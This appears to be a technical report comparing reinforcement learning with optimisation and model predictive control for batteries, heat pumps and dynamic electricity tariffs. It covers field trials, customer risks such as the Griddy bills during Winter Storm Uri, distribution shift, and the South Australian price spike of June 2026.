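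Hussain and colleagues gave RL a harder test by providing no forecast. They used a year of measurements from a commercial site in Portugal with solar panels, and simulated a 200 kWh battery. The time-of-use tariff was the same every day, so only solar output and demand were uncertain. An optimiser with perfect foresight saved €7,734, or 24.6% of the yearly cost. An optimiser that assumed each day would repeat the day before saved €7,675, or 99.2% as much. The SAC agent lost €1,284 compared with having no battery.

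Hussain and colleagues trained and tested the agent on the same year, so new conditions cannot explain this failure. They attribute it to the missing forecasts, too little training, and a reward that counts only immediate costs. The last explanation is doubtful because an RL agent maximises the sum of its rewards, which already includes the money it loses by emptying the battery too early. The missing forecasts are a more plausible cause. *State Representation Matters in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work on battery trading in which even imperfect forecasts improved an RL controller's results.

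Optimisers do worse when their forecasts are poor. Burgaud, Le Goff and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Energy Resource Management*, simulated a motorway charging station in France with solar panels and a 510 kWh battery. Their predictive controller used data from the previous four days to forecast demand and sunshine, and on the worst day its demand forecast was off by about 30%. The table includes TD3, a variant of DDPG with two critics. The right-hand column shows a single summer day on which two chargers failed at 10 a.m.

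| Controller | Cost above the perfect-foresight optimum | Earnings on the day of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 0% | €179 |
| SAC | 12.2% | €161 |
| Simple rules | 13.3% | €171 |
| TD3 | 18.3% | €158 |
| DDPG | 25.1% | €152 |
| Model predictive control | 27.9% | €173 |

SAC came first, but only 1.1 percentage points ahead of the rules. Unlike most RL agents, it was rewarded most for copying a schedule that an optimiser had calculated with hindsight, and its inputs included a solar forecast for the next 24 hours. On one sample day, SAC cost €121.63 with this reward and €133.52 with a reward based on the price alone, while the simple rules cost €125.83. On the day of the failure, all three learned policies earned less than the rules and the predictive controller. This suggests that replanning from the current situation helps when equipment breaks, though one day is weak evidence.

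In heating, the choice of method can matter less than the value placed on comfort. Liebeskind and colleagues compared two reinforcement learning methods, SAC and DDPG, with model predictive control in a detailed simulation of a Brussels house with a heat pump. The reward penalised energy use plus w times the number of degrees outside the comfort range. At the largest w they tried, energy use differed by at most 2% across the three methods. Treating comfort as a strict limit instead of a weighted penalty changed energy use by 7% to 33%. Model predictive control had the advantage of exact weather forecasts, but each learning method also had 128 rounds of tuning for every value of w.

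Liebeskind and colleagues list earlier comparisons with mixed results. A DQN for household demand response achieved 62% of the saving of model predictive control, and over a simulated year SAC saved 7.1% of energy, while three predictive controllers saved 7.2% to 8.4%. In a system combining several forms of energy, RL beat a linear predictive controller that had realistic, imperfect forecasts. These comparisons gave each method its own comfort setting, so they may mostly measure the difference between the settings.

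### Trials in real buildings and on real batteries

RL can tune a building's existing HVAC controller, replace it, work with model predictive control, or choose the temperatures that the existing controller follows (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, 2026). Choosing temperatures carries the least risk because the manufacturer's software still runs the equipment.

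Training on live systems is rare. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) finds it mainly in building energy management, where mistakes do little harm. Published trials in homes totalled only 43 days before the one in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025). The table draws on that paper's survey, with its own trial in the last row.

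| Place and year of publication | Setting | Days | Method | Baseline | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven, 2016 | Test room with solar power | 3 | Fitted Q-iteration | Measured | Less solar power sent to the grid at peak times |
| Knoxville, 2020 | Detached house, air conditioning | 5 | DQN | Simulated | 11–21% lower cost |
| Dübendorf, 2022 | Flat in a demonstration building | 5 | DDPG | Measured | 27% less energy |
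| Dübendorf, 2025 | Flat in a demonstration building | 30 | DDPG | Measured | 26–32% less energy |
| West Lafayette, 2025 | Occupied house, heat pump | 30 | Model-based RL | Measured | 20.9% less energy |

Mulayim and colleagues tested RL and model predictive control in the same 208 m² house in Indiana, built in the 1920s. Both controllers chose the thermostat setting every hour and used the same simple model of how the house gains and loses heat. An engineer fitted the model once for the predictive controller. The RL controller learned its model and the weights in its objective from past data, then adjusted them every night, without a simulator.

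The two controllers ran in different winters, 2023 and 2025, so the comparison depends on a correction for the weather. Mulayim and colleagues fitted a line to each controller's daily energy use against the outdoor temperature. Each degree colder added 5.25 kWh a day under the ordinary thermostat, 4.29 under model predictive control and 4.14 under RL, which implies savings of 18.1% for model predictive control and 20.9% for RL. The uncertainty is large because each had only 23 usable days. The 95% interval for RL runs from about 3% to 38%, and the two savings estimates do not differ significantly.

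The house was also colder under RL. The average indoor temperature was 19.9 °C with the thermostat, 19.1 °C with model predictive control and 18.3 °C with RL. Mulayim and colleagues repeated the calculation using the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, which removes the saving from a colder house. RL then saved 8.0% and model predictive control 11.3%. The difference was still not significant. The occupants reported discomfort three times under RL, the first on its second day.

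The learned model was partly wrong, and by the end of the month it implied that sunshine cooled the house. The controller still saved energy because it needed only a rough idea of the effect of its next decision. RL's clearest advantage was that it took less work to install. The team estimates about six days of work for another house instead of nine, but this estimate comes from one student's first deployment of each controller.

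Several of the larger savings in the table also have measurement problems. The Knoxville baseline was a simulation, so any error in it appears as a saving or a loss. In Dübendorf, the controlled flat was one part of a larger building. If a controller lets such a flat cool down, heat flows in from the neighbouring rooms, which then need more heating. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) examines this kind of trial.

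Rankings have been similar in larger buildings. Mulayim and colleagues report that in a commercial test building, a predictive controller based on measured data saved over 50% of energy, while the reinforcement learning method SAC saved 48%. Many failures in that building came from communication errors between the software and the building, which can stop any controller.

*Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control* (2024) reports Ruddick's battery tests in four emulated homes. The decision trees, the predictive controller and simple rules ended within about 1% of one another on cost, while the RL agent, which was still learning, had costs about a quarter higher. Commercial use has gone further than published tests. Mykhailenko mentions Capalo AI, which uses RL to manage battery trading for clients and claims large gains in profit, but gives no baseline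 for the claim.

None of the home trials with a heat pump or air conditioner tested a tariff that follows the wholesale market. The Indiana controllers, for example, worked with a fixed price of 15 cents per kWh and a charge for peak demand. Their savings show that RL can run real equipment, but are little evidence of how well it shifts demand to cheap hours.

### When is each method the better choice?

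For a battery or car charger on a day-ahead tariff, an optimiser can calculate the best plan from the published prices. It treats the physical limits as constraints and needs no training. RL has to learn the same plan from many examples, and usually needs a safety layer to guarantee that it stays within the limits. In Portugal, using the previous day's demand as the forecast achieved 99.2% of the possible saving, so a better method could have added very little.

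RL has more to offer when prices are uncertain and the owner can wait to see them. Suppose a battery can deliver 1 MWh and the price is €105. In the next hour the price will be €180 or €20 with equal probability, and in the hour after that it will be €90. An optimiser that plans with average prices compares €105, €100 and €90, and sells now. A better policy waits, sells if the price is €180, and otherwise sells an hour later at €90, which earns €135 on average. An RL agent can learn this policy by trial and error. An optimiser can also find it by planning over a tree of possible prices instead of a single forecast, but it needs a good tree. *Control-Oriented Scenario Tree Construction through Reinforcement Learning* uses RL to build one, so the two methods can work together.

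In markets where traders make deals continuously until shortly before delivery, such a tree would have to branch at every new offer. *Feature-driven reinforcement learning for photovoltaic in continuous intraday trading* (2025) cites several RL studies of these markets, including one that reported strong results for battery trading on the European exchange EPEX SPOT.

The case for RL on devices that are hard to model is plausible but less well tested. Battery wear depends on the charge level in ways that a linear programme can only approximate. Mykhailenko gives this as a reason to use RL, but models wear in the thesis as a flat cost of €10 per MWh, which a linear programme handles exactly. The three working days saved in Indiana are better evidence, although an optimiser could also use a model that updates itself.

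Decision speed matters only when controlling many devices or working at very short intervals. In the simulation by Burgaud and colleagues, SAC took 2.2 milliseconds per decision and the predictive controller took 137 milliseconds. Both are fast enough for one decision a minute. For 5,000 batteries in a five-minute market, a single processor would need 11 seconds with SAC and more than 11 minutes with the predictive controller. A controller can also get that speed by imitating an optimiser instead of learning by trial and error, as Nakıp and colleagues' network did. The SAC agent at the French charging station did best when it was rewarded for imitating an optimiser.

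## Can a retailer let a learning algorithm set its tariff?

The controllers discussed so far take the price as given. A retailer can also use a learning algorithm to set the price. In simulations, learned tariffs raise the retailer's profit and lower demand peaks. But the customers are simulated too, and none of the deep RL studies below charged its tariff to real households.

### A problem with two levels

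The retailer announces its prices, and customers then decide how much electricity to use and when. To find the best price, the retailer has to work out how customers would respond to each price it might announce. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, with the retailer as the leader and its customers as the followers.

Suppose a retailer buys electricity at 10 pence per kWh and sells it at p pence. Its customers use 100 − 2p kWh in an hour, so its profit is (p − 10) × (100 − 2p). The most profitable price is 30 pence, at which customers use 40 kWh and the retailer earns 800 pence.

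The retailer does not know that the slope is 2, and the table shows what a wrong guess costs. The last column is the customers' surplus, which is what the electricity is worth to them minus what they pay for it.

| Slope the retailer assumes | Price (pence) | Sales (kWh) | Retailer's profit (pence) | Customers' surplus (pence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 661 | 136 |
| 2 (correct) | 30 | 40 | 800 | 400 |
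| 2.5 | 25 | 50 | 750 | 625 |

A retailer that assumes a slope of 1.5 expects a profit of 1,204 pence but earns 661. Customers pay 28% more per kWh and lose two-thirds of their surplus. The opposite error costs the retailer only 50 pence and leaves customers better off, so a retailer that is unsure of the slope does better to err towards a lower price.

If the retailer has always charged a flat 30 pence per kWh, its records show only that customers use 40 kWh at that price. The demand curves 85 − 1.5p and 100 − 2p, where p is the price in pence, both fit those records.

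### Genetic algorithms and modelled customers

A retailer can build a model of its customers and search for the prices that work best in that model. *An Integrated Optimization + Learning Approach to Optimal Dynamic Pricing* (Meng, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) simulates a retailer with 100 households of up to three types. Some have software that schedules appliances at the lowest cost. Others have only a smart meter, so the retailer predicts each household's behaviour from its past use. The rest have neither, and the retailer predicts only their total demand.

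A genetic algorithm searches for 24 hourly prices between 6 and 14 cents, encoding each price as ten bits. It scores each candidate tariff by calculating the profit from every household's modelled response. With a population of 300 and 300 generations, it tries about 90,000 tariffs for each day.

The retailer earned $92.12 a day when no household had a smart meter, $120.12 when all had one, and $124.05 when all had scheduling software. Its revenue was $350 in all three cases, the most the simulated rules allowed. The extra profit therefore came entirely from buying cheaper power, and customers as a group paid the same amount however much they shifted their use. In a version with solar panels, home batteries that could sell to the grid raised the retailer's profit from $102.71 to $145.02, while customers again paid the maximum, which was $270 in this version. Customers would have shared in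 the savings only if the revenue cap had been lower.

The genetic algorithm searched well, coming within 0.1% of an exact solver's profit on three simplified problems that the solver could handle. The customer model is less certain because the retailer learns from simulated records. Meng and colleagues simulated them because they found no public data on how individual appliances respond to real-time prices.

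### Learning from the response

An online learning algorithm sets a price, observes demand and adjusts, so it needs no finished model. The usual measure of its performance is regret, the total loss compared with a retailer that knew the customers' response from the start. In the example, each hour at 38.3 pence adds 139 pence of regret.

The obvious method, often called greedy or myopic, fits a line to past prices and demand, then charges the best price for that line. It can go wrong when past prices are nearly identical. Suppose the retailer has charged 30 pence and then 30.1 pence. Demand should have dropped from 40 kWh to 39.8, but random variation hid most of the drop and it fell only to 39.99. The fitted line therefore falls by only 0.1 kWh per penny, and the "best" price is 220 pence. Jia, Tong and Zhao (2014), in *An online learning approach to dynamic pricing for demand response*,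 found abnormal prices of this kind in a few of their 10,000 simulation runs. These runs accounted for most of the greedy method's poor average result.

The greedy method can also settle permanently on a wrong price. A retailer that believes demand is 83.6 − 1.5p charges 32.9 pence and sells 34.3 kWh, exactly as it forecast, so it has no reason to revise its estimate, although it earns 784 pence instead of 800. Khezeli and Bitar (2016), in *Risk-Sensitive Learning and Pricing for Demand Response*, simulate this "incomplete learning" over 10,000 days. The greedy utility stuck to a wrong price and its losses kept growing at a steady rate.

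A test price would reveal the error. At 25 pence, the retailer would expect to sell 46.1 kWh but would sell 50. The test would lose 34 pence of profit, but the better price would then earn 16 pence more every hour, recovering the loss by the third hour. If demand varies randomly, one test is not enough.

Jia and colleagues' own method uses feedback. Their retailer has bought a certain amount of power a day ahead and wants demand to match it, so it isn't trying to raise its margin. The rule is:

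next price = average past price + γ × (average past demand − amount bought)

Suppose the retailer has bought 40 kWh, starts at 38 pence and sets γ to 0.4. Its prices are then 38, 31.6, 31.0 and 30.7 pence, approaching the correct 30. The retailer never estimates the slope. It only has to choose a large enough γ, here at least 0.25. The averaging smooths out random variation.

Jia and colleagues prove that the regret of this method grows with the logarithm of the number of days, and that no method can guarantee slower growth. In the simplest case, the expected loss on day t is proportional to 1/t. If the expected loss is £100 on the first day, it adds up to £519 over the first 100 days and £230 over the next 900. These results hold only if customers keep behaving in the same way. When simulated customers had a 25% chance each day of switching between two patterns of demand, regret grew in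 proportion to time.

Khezeli and Bitar study a utility that pays customers for using less than their baseline on days of high wholesale prices. The utility maximises the amount it can save with 90% probability. This caution makes the best payment slightly higher, because paying more makes a sufficient reduction more likely. To keep learning how customers respond, the utility shifts its payment away from the one that looks best every second day. The shift is 9.5 cents per kWh around day 16 and 1.9 cents around day 10,000, on a payment of roughly 70 cents.

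With these shifts, regret over T days grows no faster than √T × log T, so the average daily loss shrinks towards zero. If the wholesale price changes enough from day to day, the utility's payment changes with it, and the utility can learn without deliberate experiments.

### Deep reinforcement learning

Both methods assume that demand follows a straight line. Deep RL can handle more complicated demand responses and use more information. In *Dynamic Pricing Strategies for the Electricity Retail Market Using Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a PPO agent trains on wholesale prices and load data from a Chinese province in 2023. Every hour it receives the wholesale price and recent demand, and sets a retail price between ¥0.2 and ¥1.2 per kWh. Its reward is the retailer's profit. The table shows the results for 30 test days.

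| Tariff | Daily profit | Cut in peak load | Change in average bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | ¥124,000 | – | – |
| DDPG | ¥187,000 | 11.3% | +2.1% |
| TD3 | ¥193,000 | 12.8% | +1.6% |
| PPO | ¥216,000 | 16.5% | +0.8% |

Xu and colleagues see a good balance between the retailer's profit and customers' costs, but their model gives the agent no reason to keep prices low. It assumes that a 10% price rise cuts household use by 1.4% and commercial use by 3%. At any price, the retailer therefore gains more from a higher margin than it loses from lower sales. Leaving aside the smaller effect of load shifting, the most profitable price is the ¥1.2 ceiling in every hour. The small rise in bills may therefore mean only that training stopped short of the optimum, and a better-trained agent could charge much more. The comparison with the "fixed" tariff is also unclear, because that tariff varies more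 within the day than the PPO tariff does. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their retailer has no competitors, so customers cannot leave.

Shang, Mehrabi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Price Electricity for Optimal Demand Response*, instead design their algorithm to flatten the demand that remains after solar power. A neural network learns a few basic price schedules and blends them according to the weather forecast. If the schedule for sunny days charges 10 cents at noon and 30 in the evening, and the one for cloudy days charges 20 and 26, an even blend charges 15 and 28. The set of permitted schedules is convex, meaning that any blend of permitted schedules is also permitted. The network therefore stays within its limits without penalties or later corrections.

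In a test with two alternating types of weather, a method that ignored the forecast settled on roughly the average of the best schedules for each type, and it cut peaks less than a method that used the forecast. Across three simulated cities, the blended tariff reduced peaks most in Atlanta, because San Francisco needs little air conditioning and Phoenix is too hot to delay it.

Every home in these simulations has software that finds the cheapest schedule that meets its needs. The homes shift when they use electricity but never use less, so doubling all prices would raise their bills without changing their consumption. A profit-seeking retailer with such customers would charge as much as the law allows.

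Other studies build customers' interests into the design. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Decision-Making Strategy Considering User Satisfaction Feedback* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adds a measure of user satisfaction. *A two-level load-utility balancing model for multi-source smart grids* (Song, Zhang and Jia, 2026) rewards agents for balancing the welfare of supplier and users, which narrowed the gap between them by 46.9% while total welfare stayed about the same as with a genetic algorithm. In *Deep reinforcement learning based dynamic pricing for demand response* (Fraija, Henao and colleagues, 2024), the agent adjusts a price curve within set limits and simulated homes with electric heating respond with their planned consumption, repeating the exchange until the two sides agree. Fraija and colleagues point out that most earlier studies set no price limits.

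### Simulated and real households

In *Advancing Renewable Electricity Consumption with Reinforcement Learning*, Tolovski (2020) reported that nobody had yet tried learned dynamic pricing in a physical environment, and blamed the lack of a simulator that could reliably estimate its safety and cost. In *Towards Affordable Energy*, Aguilar Escamilla, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain that past data cannot replace a simulator because they do not show how customers would accept, adapt to or tire of new prices. They built DR-Gym, a simulator in which a utility offers bill credits to 50 homes.

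A simulator's usefulness depends on how realistically it models customers. DR-Gym draws customer behaviour from ranges in published surveys and does not fit it to any particular group of households. The printed formula even makes customers slightly less likely to accept a larger credit, presumably because of a sign error. An agent trained with such an error would learn it as if it were true.

Field trials have measured how much real households respond to tariffs designed by people. Across 15 trials in a review that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues cite, peak demand fell by 3% to 20%. A retailer that does not know where its customers fall in that range could make a much larger error than confusing a slope of 1.5 with one of 2.

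*Field Experimental Evidence on the Effect of Pricing on Residential Electricity Conservation* followed 280 Texas households for two years. Critical-peak prices cut their consumption by 14% in the peak hours of the hottest days, and 74% of that reduction came from air conditioning. In a related pilot with cheap night-time power, electric-car owners responded strongly by programming their chargers.

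Automation can adjust a household's electricity use as prices change. Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, randomly encouraged households to switch on a thermostat feature that responds to time-of-use prices. It reduced air conditioning in the expensive afternoon hours, and customers rarely overrode it. Resources' summary of the 2,133-customer experiment, *Savings versus Comfort*, reports that the thermostats also cooled homes in advance in the early morning, when electricity was cheap.

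The largest effect comes from a tariff under which software controls car charging and follows real-time wholesale prices. *AI in Charge* randomised payments for joining the tariff and found that household demand in peak hours fell by 42% over more than a year. The result applies to car owners who agreed to let software control their charging, and it does not show how people respond to a price.

Few customers volunteer for new tariffs. In a British Gas trial, the most successful email led 2.4% of recipients to sign up for a time-of-use tariff, according to Users TCP's *Improving uptake of time-of-use tariffs* (2024). If 2.4% of customers joined and each cut peak use by 14%, total peak demand would fall by only 0.3%. Volunteers may also be unusually flexible, so a tariff tuned to them could overcharge other customers or fail to change their electricity use.

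Automated customers also make demand harder to learn. If one hour becomes a penny cheaper than another, scheduling software may move a car's entire charge to the cheaper hour, and no smooth curve such as 100 − 2p can describe that jump. The software may also be learning. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Modeling, Simulating, and Optimizing Energy Markets* (Levy, Segev and colleagues, 2026) simulates a system operator that learns prices while homes with batteries learn to respond, so the demand the operator observes depends on how much the homes have learned so far.

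### Experiments and unequal prices

A retailer can learn how customers respond to prices only by varying them, and customers pay for the experiment. A household that uses 10 kWh on an evening when the test price is 10 pence per kWh above normal pays £1 more. Shoppers can decline to buy an expensive jacket, but few people can do without heating on a cold evening. Xu and colleagues recognise the risk of experimenting on a live market and suggest learning offline, which would need records of past prices that varied.

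Less harmful experiments exist. Khezeli and Bitar's utility varies a payment that customers are free to ignore, so nobody's bill rises because of a test. *Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025) randomised the timing of peak events separately for each household, so researchers can compare a household with itself at other times and with its neighbours at the same time. A retailer could copy this design and refund anyone whose bill rose.

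An algorithm that learns how each customer responds to price could also charge each one a different price. Suppose the demand of 100 − 2p kWh comes from two groups. Flexible households use 40 − p, and households that depend more on electricity use 60 − p. The retailer earns 800 pence if it charges everyone 30 pence, but 850 if it charges the flexible group 25 pence and the dependent group 35. The households least able to cut back would then pay the most, even though the algorithm received no data on income or health.

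Meng and colleagues charge all customers the same price but propose separate prices for each customer type as future work. A single dynamic tariff can also burden customers unequally. In the experiment by Blonz and colleagues, the thermostats raised temperatures above the preferred level mainly for customers who were usually at home during the day.

### Griddy and the Texas winter storm

Griddy, a Texas retailer, charged its customers the wholesale price of electricity plus a monthly fee of $9.99. During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, the wholesale price stayed at its cap of $9,000 per MWh ($9 per kWh) for more than 72 consecutive hours. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report that some residential customers in Texas faced bills above $10,000.

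At $9 per kWh, a $9,900 bill corresponds to 1,100 kWh. A large house with electric heating could use that much by drawing 15 kW continuously for about three days. At a flat 15 cents per kWh, the same electricity would cost $165.

Griddy's tariff involved no learning. A better scheduling algorithm at home would have helped little, because for three days there were no cheap hours, and households could save only by using less heating in freezing weather. Griddy urged customers to switch retailers as the storm approached, but many could not do so in time. The company filed for bankruptcy the following month, and Texas later banned residential plans tied directly to wholesale prices.

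### Caps, hedges and opt-outs

A price cap protects customers from high wholesale prices and from a retailer's mistakes. In the example, a cap of 32 pence would stop the retailer with the wrong slope from charging 38.3. Its profit would rise from 661 to 792 pence, and the customers' surplus from 136 to 324. But if the wholesale price rose to 40 pence, the retailer would lose 8 pence on every kWh, or 288 pence an hour. Customers would also have no reason to save power when it is scarcest.

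A hedge protects customers without removing that incentive. Suppose a household buys 30 kWh a day in advance at 17 cents per kWh and pays or receives the wholesale price for any difference. When the wholesale price is $9 per kWh, the household pays $5.10 if it uses exactly 30 kWh, where a Griddy customer would have paid $270. If it uses 25 kWh, it sells back the other 5 and ends the day $39.90 ahead. If it uses 40 kWh, it pays $95.10, so a household whose consumption doubles in a cold spell would still face a large bill.

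The seller of the hedge charges for taking on the risk. A premium of 1 cent per kWh would cost this household about $110 a year. If the amount the household can buy in advance depends on its past consumption, it also has a reason to use more electricity before that amount is set.

Credits can lower bills too. In DR-Gym, a PPO agent reduced the average of the highest 5% of bills by 18% to 24% compared with offering no credits, but most of that reduction is probably just the discount. The simulated customers pay a fixed 15 cents per kWh minus the credit, so wholesale price spikes never affect their bills. The agent spent 72% to 85% of a budget averaging $2 per home per day, on bills of about $7.

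The right to leave a tariff protects customers only if they can use it before the expensive days arrive. Customers who cannot shift their consumption have the most reason to return to a flat tariff, which then becomes more expensive because it serves more people who use power in the evening. The algorithm keeps learning from the flexible customers who remain, so its estimates describe the others less and less well.

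## Does a policy trained on past prices still work when conditions change, and how can that be tested?

A policy can lose most of its value when market prices differ from those it was trained on. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a policy is trained on and those it is used in. In electricity, it comes from price spikes too rare to learn from, new power plants and rules, unusual weather, bad data, and simulators that ignore the policy's own effect on the price. An optimiser avoids some of these problems because it recalculates from current information, but its forecasts often rely on the same past data.

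### Price spikes too rare to learn from

A battery can earn a large share of its income in a few hours. South Australia's wholesale price averaged A$86 per MWh from April to June 2026, and high prices on 21 and 22 June contributed A$13 of that, according to *Quarterly Energy Dynamics Q2 2026* (2026) by the market operator, AEMO. The number of price spikes also varies greatly from year to year. Australia's main market had 83 half-hourly prices above A$3,000 in the second quarter of 2025 and six a year later, according to the Australian Energy Regulator's *Significant electricity prices April to June 2026* (2026).

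Suppose that on 50 evenings a year a battery can sell 1 MWh immediately for A$300. If it waits, it has a 4% chance of selling at A$10,000 and otherwise gets A$100, for an average of A$496. A year has two of these price spikes on average, but 40% of years have one or none. In a year with one spike, waiting would have earned an average of only A$298, so a policy trained on that year would sell immediately. In later years it would earn A$196 less per evening, on average, than a policy that waits.

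An optimiser that plans with a single forecast makes the same mistake, because the most likely price after waiting is A$100. An optimiser that uses probabilities has to estimate them from the same short record, but its operator can change the 4% by hand, whereas a learned policy needs retraining.

### New plant and new rules

New batteries change the daily price pattern on which older batteries' policies were trained. In Australia's main market, batteries set the price in 36% of intervals in the second quarter of 2026, up from 17% a year earlier, according to AEMO. *Batteries start to drive up midday prices* (Leitch, 2026) attributes a later rise in midday prices, from about zero to A$25–30 within 30 days, to battery charging. A policy that had learned to charge only below A$10 would now sit idle at midday, even though energy bought at A$30 still earns a good profit when sold at A$100 in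 the evening. An optimiser with a reasonable forecast would keep charging.

*State Representation Matters in Deep Reinforcement Learning* measured how much worse such policies perform when conditions change. It trained a deep Q-network to run a simulated pumped-storage plant on Belgian day-ahead prices from 2007 to 2009, and kept the version that did best on prices from 2010 and 2011. It then tested that version, without retraining, on later Belgian prices and in 39 other European price zones. The table shows profit as a share of what perfect foresight would have earned. The simple rule in the table pumps when the price is low compared with the previous 34 hours and generates when it is high.

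| What the policy observes | Belgium 2010–11 | Belgium 2012–25 | Median of 39 other zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price level and calendar | 78.9% | 28.8% | 5.7% |
| Price relative to recent prices | 26.7% | 10.3% | 1.3% |
| Price forecast | 54.9% | 33.4% | 26.8% |
| All three | 85.3% | 55.6% | 47.5% |
| Simple rule, no learning | 49.7% | 37.4% | 29.2% |

The simple rule also did worse after 2011, so part of the decline reflects a harder market. But the policy that relied on price levels lost 50 percentage points, compared with 12 for the rule. The policy's training prices averaged €51 and never fell below zero, whereas the later period includes the energy crisis of 2021–22 and prices down to −€500. Relative prices alone did not help, because they make a gap of €5 in a calm week look much like a gap of €200 in a volatile one. Combining all three kinds of input worked best, although seven zones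 stayed below 20%. A real operator would retrain long before 13 years had passed, so a well-run battery would lose less than these results suggest.

In a New York test, Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026), in *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection*, compared a PPO agent with an optimiser that used model predictive control. They trained the agent on data from 2018 and 2019 to run a simulated 10 MWh battery. They then tested it in February and March 2020, and again during the lockdown that spring, when the typical daily price gap was 28% of its training level. The agent's profit per two weeks fell by 41%, from $30.59 to $18.04. Profit under model predictive control that allowed for battery wear fell by 38%, from $36.77 to $22.94. A version that ignored wear lost $400 per two weeks before the lockdown and $686 during it, so leaving out the cost of wear reduced profit far more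 than the change in the market did.

The profits are tiny because both successful controllers left the battery almost idle. In the lockdown test, the PPO agent traded only about 2 MWh in two weeks. It also depended more on its forecast than model predictive control did. When Chen, Kuo and Ou replaced the forecast with a cruder one that carried the latest prices forward, PPO lost about half its profit and model predictive control lost about a quarter.

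Rule changes can stop a policy from running. The German day-ahead market switched from hourly to quarter-hourly prices in October 2025. A neural network built for 24 daily prices cannot take 96 as input, so its developer has to redesign and retrain it. An optimiser needs only a shorter time step, unless it relies on a neural network for its forecasts.

### Weather outside the record

On 21 June 2026, wind farms in Australia's main market generated 24 GWh, the lowest daily total since 13 June 2024, according to the wind engineer David Osmond's calculation for Renew Economy's *Big batteries caught short*. Training data starting in July 2024 would have included no earlier day with so little wind generation.

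Building controllers face the same problem when the weather or the building differs from the simulator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) tested a heating agent in simulated buildings with worse properties than the one it had trained on. Temperatures typically missed the comfort range by only about 0.1 °C, but the agent used more energy in every altered building, which a test of comfort alone would have missed. *ADAPT* (2026) proposes a controller meant to transfer between summer and winter and between Stockholm and Arizona. It notes that most existing transfer methods still need data from the new setting.

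An optimiser with a physical model has an advantage in conditions outside the recorded range. If a house loses heat in proportion to the temperature difference, that equation still holds at −15 °C when the records stop at −5 °C, whereas the data don't constrain a neural network's output at that temperature. The advantage is only partial, because heat pumps become less efficient in the cold, and an engineer who fitted the model in mild weather may have underestimated the drop in efficiency.

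### Faulty and tampered data

Wrong inputs can worsen an optimiser's decisions as easily as a learned policy's. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, simulated factories that shift production to cheap hours. A neural network forecast German prices from expected demand, wind and solar power, and an optimiser planned production from the forecast. A simulated attacker altered the network's inputs, for instance to make expensive hours look cheap. When the changes were too small for a person to notice, the factories kept about 90% of their savings compared with steady production.

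The direction of a forecast error matters more than its size. Suppose power will cost €50 per MWh in one hour and €60 in another. An attack that adds €30 to both forecasts does no harm, because the first hour still looks cheaper. An attack that raises the first forecast by €6 and lowers the second by €6 makes the second hour look cheaper, so the factory buys then and pays €10 more per MWh. The first attack would still look much worse in a general test of forecast accuracy.

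A policy that keeps learning faces a further risk because it also trains on bad readings. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel cooling system whose temperature forecaster learns from new data every five minutes. The system rejects readings outside a plausible range and limits how far any single update can change the model. These checks do not obviously protect against a sensor that drifts by a tenth of a degree a week, since each reading looks plausible. An optimiser with a fixed model would plan badly while the sensor was wrong, but would recover as soon as someone replaced the sensor.

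### South Australia, 21 June 2026

On 21 June 2026, a cold, still evening emptied many of South Australia's batteries just before prices spiked. *South Australia hits AU$20,300/MWh price cap twice in one evening* (Heynes, 2026) reports that five-minute prices reached the cap then in force twice in the 2 hours and 35 minutes from 7.35 pm. The table shows estimates from NEMPulse, an independent dashboard that uses public data. Two more batteries were offline.

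| Battery | Behaviour | State of charge, start to end | Estimated revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mannum | Discharged | 21.4% to 3.2% | A$151,740 |
| Torrens Island | Discharged | 16.1% to 1.4% | A$107,230 |
| Hornsdale | Discharged | 24.6% to 12.4% | A$70,810 |
| Dalrymple North | Discharged | – | A$16,180 |
| Seven others | Mostly idle | – | A$1,010 to A$10,120 each |
| Lake Bonney | Charged | – | −A$14,160 |
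| Templers | Charged | – | −A$35,410 |

These estimates are rough because they ignore when each battery traded. Templers' reported loss, for example, is almost exactly its average charging rate of 3.5 MW multiplied by the duration and the average price of A$3,900 per MWh. Energy-Storage.News' *Decisions look obvious after the event*, an interview published a week later, mentions a battery that charged at 95 MW when the price was at the cap. Five minutes of that would cost about A$160,700, far more than any loss in the table.

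In the interview, Sahand Karimi, chief executive of OptiGrid, which sells battery optimisation software, says that the charge batteries had left when the spikes began largely determined the outcome, because many had already sold at A$300 to A$500 earlier in the evening. The regulator's data support this. Batteries offered an average of 759 MW in the hour before the spikes but between 119 and 572 MW during them, and their operators mostly cited a low or falling state of charge. Wind farms averaged 85 MW over the two days, out of 2,766 MW installed, and limits on the power lines from Victoria restricted imports.

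Karimi also calls the quality of the algorithm the critical variable, but that claim is harder to establish. At 7.01 pm, the market operator forecast a price of A$153 for the half-hour ending at 8 pm, and the actual price was A$8,689. Given that forecast, selling at A$300 was a reasonable decision, and one evening is not enough to separate skill from luck. The public data also do not show which batteries used learned policies, so the event shows how hard the problem is for any software but is not evidence against RL in particular.

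The ranking would also change if it covered the next morning. The price averaged A$20,300 per MWh over the half-hour to 8 am on 22 June, so a MWh saved until then was worth more than twice as much as one sold in the evening's best half-hour. Battery offers had dropped from 326 MW to 1 MW, and shortly afterwards to zero. Operators could have recharged overnight at around A$250 per MWh, according to Leitch in Renew Economy's report, but that would have been profitable only if another spike followed.

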